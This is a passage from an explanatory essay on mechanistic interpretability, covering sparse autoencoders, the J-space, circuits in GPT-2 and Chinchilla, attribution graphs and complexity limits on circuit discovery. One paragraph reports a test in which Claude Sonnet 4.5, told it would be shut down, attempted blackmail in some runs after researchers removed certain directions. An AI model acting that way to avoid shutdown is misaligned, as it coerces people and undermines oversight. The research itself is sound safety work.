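Autoencoders trained with the $\lambda$ penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are correct, since a method can produce the same error every time.

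Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has found the right features only if they know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When every feature was equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the features from this data.

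This can happen because a large dictionary allows so many combinations. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activations, even if none of the directions is right.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data in which some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, and the most common 8% account for about 55% of all the activity in this data. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the features.

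The same researchers also compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values, or kept them close to random values:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well people's or models' descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
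| Making precise changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the usual scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, but the poor "random" dictionary was only partly random and may have learned a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, and training could freely adjust when the feature was active.

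In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models' activations. A language model described the resulting features and tested the descriptions on new text. In many settings, the descriptions' scores were close to those for the trained models.

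A possible explanation is that even a random network produces similar activations each time it receives the same word, so a dictionary can contain a feature that is correctly labelled "Tuesday". The label describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders might accurately represent the simple computation that a random network performs.

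They also found that features in later layers depended less and less on particular tokens in the trained models but not in the randomised ones, a difference the scores had not shown. This is what one would expect if the trained models were building up more abstract concepts. Earlier researchers had found clearer differences. Trained models scored higher than randomised ones among one-layer transformers, and yielded much more meaningful features among models of chess. So sparse autoencoders pick up some of what training adds, even though a good average score doesn't prove it.

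Practical results are just as mixed. Google DeepMind found autoencoders disappointing in March 2025, but they later helped Anthropic study Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence fits Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses. A dictionary that misses most of the features can still give researchers leads to investigate, but they can't use it to rule out deception.

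### Counts along a curve

Even a better list of features might be the wrong kind of description. Sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a direction that can be present more or less strongly. But the network that adds modulo 113 represents each number by its position on a set of circles, so the strength of any one direction is not enough to identify the number.

A dictionary can approximate a ring by dividing it into arcs, with one entry for each. If it has twelve entries, 30 degrees apart, a point halfway between two entries is 15 degrees from each, and the nearest entry alone leaves about 7% of the point's squared length unexplained. More entries would reduce the error but lengthen the list, and a reader couldn't tell from the list that the entries form a ring.

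Large models contain structures of this kind. Engels and colleagues cite circular representations that researchers have found in Mistral and Llama models. In October 2025, Gurnee and others reported that a language model represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. A model can use this count to decide where to break the line.

This undermines counting features as a way to measure understanding, but it doesn't rule out explanation in general. "The position along this curve gives the length of the line" is a shorter and more informative description than a list of dozens of separate features for different lengths. However, someone has to notice the curve first, because a sparse autoencoder is not designed to find curves.

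### The J-space

Another way to build a dictionary is to start from the words a model can output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) summarises a longer paper from the same month, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in Claude models that make a particular word more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

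Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 in the middle of the model raises the final score for "spider" by 0.03, on average over many texts. That activation then has a value of 3 in the direction for "spider". The researchers calculated such effects for all the activations at once, using a table of slopes called a Jacobian:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over 1,000 prompts and all positions } t' \ge t.$$

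Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the weights the model uses to turn its final activations into scores gives one direction per vocabulary token. Averaging over many prompts picks out patterns that generally make a word available, even when the model does not go on to use it.

The J-lens reads the activity at some point in the model by ranking tokens by how strongly their directions are present. The J-space consists of all activity that is a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It resembles the output of a sparse autoencoder, except that its dictionary of directions is fixed in advance by their effect on words.

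The J-space accounts for only a small part of the model's activity, which makes it a very poor dictionary by the usual measure of coverage. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

It still has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 questions with an unstated middle step.

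A further experiment compared the size of a signal with its effect on the model's answer. The researchers found the model's full representation of the middle step without using the J-lens. Only about 10% to 15% of its variance lay in the J-space. Swapping just that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity fixed, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had passed through the J-space.

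They also tried removing the J-space. At every token, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active directions, except those for words that the model was about to produce. The effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Effect of the strongest ablation |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding an answer in a passage | Almost none |
| Summarising, translating, writing sonnets | Falls well below an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
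| Questions with an unstated middle step | Accuracy falls to near zero |

Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less need to hold intermediate results internally.

Most processing therefore runs outside the J-space, including processing that uses the same information as the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

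Character counting gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing those in the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same change had no effect on where it broke its lines. A researcher who relied on the J-lens would have missed the count that the model used to break lines.

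The boundary of the J-space depends partly on the method. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no single direction for "prompt injection". Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, and they think it captures only part of the structure they are looking for, so the true share of activity that plays this role may be larger than 10%. They also can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

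For safety, it matters most whether dangerous reasoning passes through the small part that people can read. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active. After the researchers removed those directions, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This agrees with the earlier steering experiments on the same model, but this time the readings pointed to the cause before the model had written anything. The researchers warn, however, that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might run outside the J-space, as the line-breaking does.

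## How components work together in language models

Even a complete list of a model's features would not explain its answers. Researchers also have to find out how some parts activate others and how those parts together produce the output. In language models, they tried this first with whole attention heads, later with features, and most recently with individual weights.

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

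*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" here. A person could find the answer by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

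They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to the output with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If Mary's lead over John fell sharply, the head mattered. They then looked in the same way for the heads that influenced those heads, and sorted what they found into seven groups:

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
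|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Connect the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | Also detect the repetition, using the record at "went" |
| Inhibition heads | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
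| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages. In the intact model, Mary's score was 3.56 higher than John's on average, which made "Mary" about 35 times as likely. With only the circuit, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original, and "Mary" was about 22 times as likely.

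The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model works by discarding a repeated name, a text that repeats both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

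The 87% figure overstates how much they explained, because they left the MLP layers running and did not work out what those layers contribute. The model could still do the task with any single MLP layer removed except the first, but not with all the later ones removed together. The test also covers only the choice between two names. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences but gives the right name an average probability of 49%, since other words could follow too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the model, probably because it counts success differently.

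### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all the ordinary name movers at once, Mary's lead surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup name movers took over the copying. This is an example of self-repair, which makes experiments on single components hard to interpret.

Of the eight heads that contributed most after the removal, four had already behaved much like name movers, but one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that dropout is responsible. This training method switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend too heavily on any one of them.

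Because language models can contain backup components, a circuit can work well alone and still be incomplete. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do a task, a researcher who finds only one will see it perform perfectly. Removing that circuit from the full model reveals the omission, because the model can still do the task with the other one.

Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. The results were similar when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that made the results differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of Mary's normal lead. Most of these combinations mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

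An explanation of an ordinary answer can leave out backup heads, because no components have been removed. But researchers also want to repair models by changing their components, and an explanation that omits the backups will mislead them about the result.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The paper studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test once it has identified the answer's text. A smaller model from the same family, with seven billion weights, could hardly do this.

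Researchers found that 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the direct support for the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. When they copied the activations of those 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most interesting of the 45 heads were the "correct letter" heads. Other heads gather information from the text of the right answer, and the correct letter heads use it to attend to the letter beside that answer and raise that letter's score. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce each head's queries and keys to three numbers without harming its performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these numbers meant "first item in the list", "second item" and so on, and changed the format of the questions to test this.

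| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | The simplified heads work as before |
| Random letters such as O, E, B, P instead of A, B, C, D | They recover only a third to a half of the lost performance |
| The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of letters | Chinchilla itself does badly, and these heads seem not to contribute |

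With random letters, the queries and keys of the main head pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. A made-up example shows why length matters. If the right letter has an attention score of 4 and the other three have 0, the right letter gets 95% of the attention. If the query and the key are both half as long, the score falls to 1 and the right letter gets only 48%.

The description "second item in the list" was therefore partly right, but the heads also depended on the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads' behaviour in a short program, and warned that its variable names are only a first approximation. They think the details it leaves out would matter for an unusual input, such as answers labelled 1, 2, C and D. So the methods for finding important components worked in a much larger model, but it was much harder to describe those components in words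 that hold for new inputs.

### Tracing a single answer

Whole heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, so Anthropic's researchers chose features as their units instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

They begin by training a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates what happens between two places. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

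$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token.

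The researchers then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, this altered network predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but not too confidently. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

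When the attention patterns are held fixed, the influences on a feature add up. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ multiplied by the weight between them. For example, a "Dallas" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total is 2.2, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if this total is above its threshold.

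Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A pruning algorithm keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers label the features and combine those that play similar roles, such as several features related to Texas, into a single box. They do this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

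*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and features for naming a capital together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

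The graph describes the altered network, so the researchers checked the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

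This last result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed during an intervention, which guarantees that some of the internal effects will match the graph. The researchers themselves give most weight to changes in the model's output.

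The graphs also revealed, unexpectedly, that when the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. An experienced researcher can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing that picture can take longer. Their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

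Because the original attribution graphs fix the attention patterns, they also show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name, the crucial step is that some attention heads make others attend to Mary instead of John. These graphs would leave that step unexplained.

Later in 2025, Kamath and others extended the method to trace how features influence attention through queries and keys. Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI consider this progress but note that attention computations are usually spread over many heads, so the resulting circuits are rarely simple.

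A graph can also be simpler than the model's actual computation. On a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. Transcoders that work across layers merge such repeated steps, so the exchange disappears from their graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the exchange really happens in the model, the simpler graph misrepresents it. They also made the same change in the original model and its substitute and compared the effects, which were reasonably similar one layer later but differed considerably more over further layers.

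### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Sometimes a model is hard to explain because it has no single method for a task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to produce the right answers, and that the set of neurons differed somewhat for each of the four arithmetic operations.

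Many of these neurons follow a rule that a person can recognise. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each adds one point, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 150–180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
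|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single neuron calculates the answer, but the model still outputs 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy on the problems where the rule applied did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

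This explains how a model can be good at arithmetic without a reliable method for it, but it explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer relevant neurons for problems the model got wrong than for those it got right. They found more on average, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. To predict a particular mistake, a researcher would therefore need to know the strengths of many neurons as well as the list of rules.

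Attribution graphs gave a similar picture of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the result, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91.

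They also found a mathematical reason why the model needs intermediate steps. At the first stage, a feature's total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$\text{total}(1, 4) + \text{total}(2, 3) = \text{total}(1, 3) + \text{total}(2, 4).$$

A feature that responded to every sum equal to 5 would need positive totals for $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$. Together, those totals equal the combined totals for $1 + 3$ and $2 + 4$, so the feature would also respond to at least one of these sums. The model therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. It first needs features for narrower combinations, such as particular pairs of final digits.

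The many rules may have something in common. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found evidence that they use a method like the clock in the small addition network, with separate calculations for several moduli. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found largely perform the same calculations at different levels of precision, although some, such as those for numbers that start with 95, do not fit this pattern. So a description shorter than a list of neurons may exist, but it would leave out some of what the model does. Nikankin and colleagues note that they chose the types of rule themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

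### Training a model with few connections

All these studies examine models that were not designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to be easier to understand by making nearly all the weights zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

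The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the network by replacing activations with their averages. They removed as much as they could while the model still typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

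The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model writes a double mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

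A second circuit uses an average over the tokens to determine whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so with ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. With twenty tokens the average is 0.1, and the model writes one too few.

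Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it by giving the full model longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Gao hoped for this kind of result when he argued that people who understand a mechanism can tell when it will fail. The researchers who studied Chinchilla, by contrast, had to try new labels to find out where their explanation failed.

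The main drawback of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most advanced models. The team also has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models easy to interpret. The three circuits they studied by hand were among the simplest, and each took about a day's work. More complicated tasks still involved neurons with several functions.

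The method also explains a newly trained model rather than one already in use. Because the training restriction changes the weights, an ordinary model might close quotation marks in another way. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways, but not that every step between input and output is the same.

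### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and divide its weights into simpler parts. Gao and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which write a network's weights as a sum of components and try to make only a few of them matter for any one input. A small example shows why this could help:

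$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(1, 1)$, the first component gives $(3, 3)$ and the second gives zero. On the input $(1, -1)$, the first gives zero and the second gives $(1, -1)$. Only one component is active for each input, although all four original weights are used both times. A researcher could study the two components separately but would learn little from any single weight.

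The same four weights can be split in infinitely many other ways. For example, putting the 2s in one component and the 1s in another would mean that both inputs need both components. A split is useful only if most real inputs need few components, and a large model may not have such a split. The advantage over a transcoder is that the components add up to the model's own weights, so researchers are studying the model itself rather than a substitute.

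For language models, the evidence is still mostly about sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models individually, but far fewer in ordinary models such as Pythia-70m. It treats finding an interpretable way to divide up an ordinary model's weights as an open problem. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes a decomposition for extracting circuits.

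### From single prompts to the whole network

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. At two hours each, a million graphs would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. The effort would be worthwhile only if the graphs had enough in common for researchers to stop early.

Graphs for different prompts have some features in common. The "capital" features that help to produce "Austin" have counterparts in the graph for "Sacramento", and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for addition are also active in quite different texts that happen to require a sum. But a feature can play different roles, so a label based on one graph can be wrong for another. For example, one of the features they labelled "Texas" responds to texts about law and government in that state, which makes no difference to the question about Dallas but might matter in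 a question about a Texan court.

Reading the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights would be better, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active together. The researchers call this interference.

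To remove it, they multiplied each connection by a measure of how active the first feature is when the second is active:

$$\text{adjusted weight}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{average of } a_s a_t}{\text{average of } a_t} \times \text{weight}_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.2 to feature T and usually has a strength of 10 when T is active, so its adjusted weight is 2. Feature B has a weight of 5 to T but is never active when T is, so its adjusted weight is 0. Many more of the connections made sense after this adjustment. Ameisen and colleagues say the adjustment can make very weak connections look important and handles inhibition badly.

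I think the adjustment has a more serious weakness for anyone worried about rare cases, because its averages come from ordinary text. If an unusual prompt activates A and B together, the connection from B adds 5 to T for every unit of B's strength, but a map based on the adjusted weights would not show that connection. An attacker who searches for strange prompts is looking for such combinations.

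The method works best when researchers restrict it to a small subject. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features were then easy to interpret, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This extended the analysis from one prompt to many, but it relied on being able to list every problem in advance, which nobody can do for the questions people might ask about Texas.

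## What mathematical results say about the limits of explanation

Tools for finding features and circuits keep improving, so their failures to date can't establish the limits of explanation. A proof might, because it would also cover tools that nobody has invented yet. Theorists have claimed that there are limits on how quickly anyone can find a circuit and how short an accurate explanation can be, and that more than one explanation can fit the same network. There is also an argument, based on examples rather than a proof, that some trained systems have no shortcut description at all.

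### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers may want to find a network's smallest circuit, the fewest neurons that still give the network's answer when they remove all the others. The 512 neurons of the addition network have $2^{512}$ subsets, about $10^{154}$. As with the positions in Nim, this large number doesn't by itself prove that the search is hard, because there may be a method that avoids trying every subset.

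Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, prove that it has none that always works, if two widely believed conjectures are true. They study multilayer perceptrons $M$ that answer 0 or 1, and define a circuit $C$ as any subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. One of their problems is this:

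$$\text{Given } M, \text{ an input } x \text{ and a number } u, \text{ is there a circuit } C \text{ with } |C| \le u \text{ and } C(x) = M(x)?$$

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains these problems. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. The circuit problem is in NP because running a proposed circuit once on $x$ is enough to check it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and the conjecture that none exists is called P ≠ NP.

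To prove that the circuit problem is NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues convert an old puzzle called Clique into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some group of $k$ people at a party all know one another. In outline, the network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are active. A group of $k$ people contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the output neuron is active only if at least that many pair neurons are active.

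Let $k$ be 3, and suppose five guests sit around a table and each knows only their two neighbours. The network has $5 + 5 + 2 = 12$ neurons, one for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two others. A circuit needs three pair neurons to keep the output active, and any three of these pairs involve at least four guests, so the smallest circuit has $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$ neurons. If three of the guests all knew one another, the smallest circuit would have only $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$. A fast way to tell whether an eight-neuron circuit exists would therefore also solve the puzzle of whether three guests all know one another. That puzzle is easy for three people, but the same construction works for any $k$, and nobody knows a fast method for large groups.

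Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help. If a fast algorithm always found a circuit at most ten neurons larger than the smallest, someone could run it on eleven copies of a network joined into one. The result would contain at most ten surplus neurons, so at least one copy would have none, and the circuit found there would be the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms, though this theorem leaves open whether some algorithm always comes within a factor of two.

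Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that the search for a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the network's depth and the circuit's size both stay small. If the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1] is true, no algorithm for this search can limit the explosive growth in running time to a factor that depends only on those two quantities. Such a limit can make a large difference. For a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 1,000, an algorithm that takes $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$ steps needs about a million, while one that takes $1{,}000^{10}$ steps needs $10^{30}$.

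Their later paper also sorts a range of other questions by difficulty:

| Question about a multilayer perceptron | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most $u$ neurons match the network on one input? | NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) |
| Does some circuit of at most $u$ neurons match it on every input? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the answer to one input? | NP-complete |
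| Which neurons respond to every input in one set and to none in another? | In P |
| Which circuit matches the network on one input and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | In P |

Problems that are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete are probably harder than any problem in NP, because checking a proposed circuit means considering every possible input. Testing a circuit on a sample of prompts therefore doesn't establish that it holds for the rest.

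The kind of circuit in the last row is a useful compromise. One can find it by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automatic method, which deletes components whose removal makes little difference, succeeds because it solves roughly this easier problem. However, the resulting circuit may keep hundreds of neurons that do nothing.

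These theorems show that no fast algorithm works on every network, including networks built to encode party puzzles. None of them is about a trained network, which may be much easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find circuits that don't match the network or that change with the settings. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem too. Existing software also works reasonably well in practice on many NP-complete problems, and programmers could translate the one-input questions into a form it accepts. Others are looking for guarantees in more manageable cases, as the subtitle of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), "Automated Circuit Discovery with Provable Guarantees", suggests.

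Researchers may not need the smallest circuit to explain a network's behavior. Wang and colleagues gave an informative account of how GPT-2 chooses a name without showing that their 26 attention heads were the fewest possible. Nanda and colleagues understood the addition network by looking for waves in its weights, without searching through subsets of neurons.

### What a shorter explanation has to leave out

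Even if the search were easy, the explanation might have to be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. A table of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes $K(f)$ by at most the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every $f$.

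Rao's central theorem formalizes Hendrycks and Hiscott's informal compression argument: if an explanation $g$ is simpler than the model $f$ by more than a small constant, then $g(x) \ne f(x)$ for at least one input $x$. Otherwise, $g$ would agree with $f$ on every input, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $f$ would be no more complex than $g$.

A counting argument shows how rarely a function has a short exact explanation. There is one empty program, two programs of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than $k$ bits is

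$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1.$$

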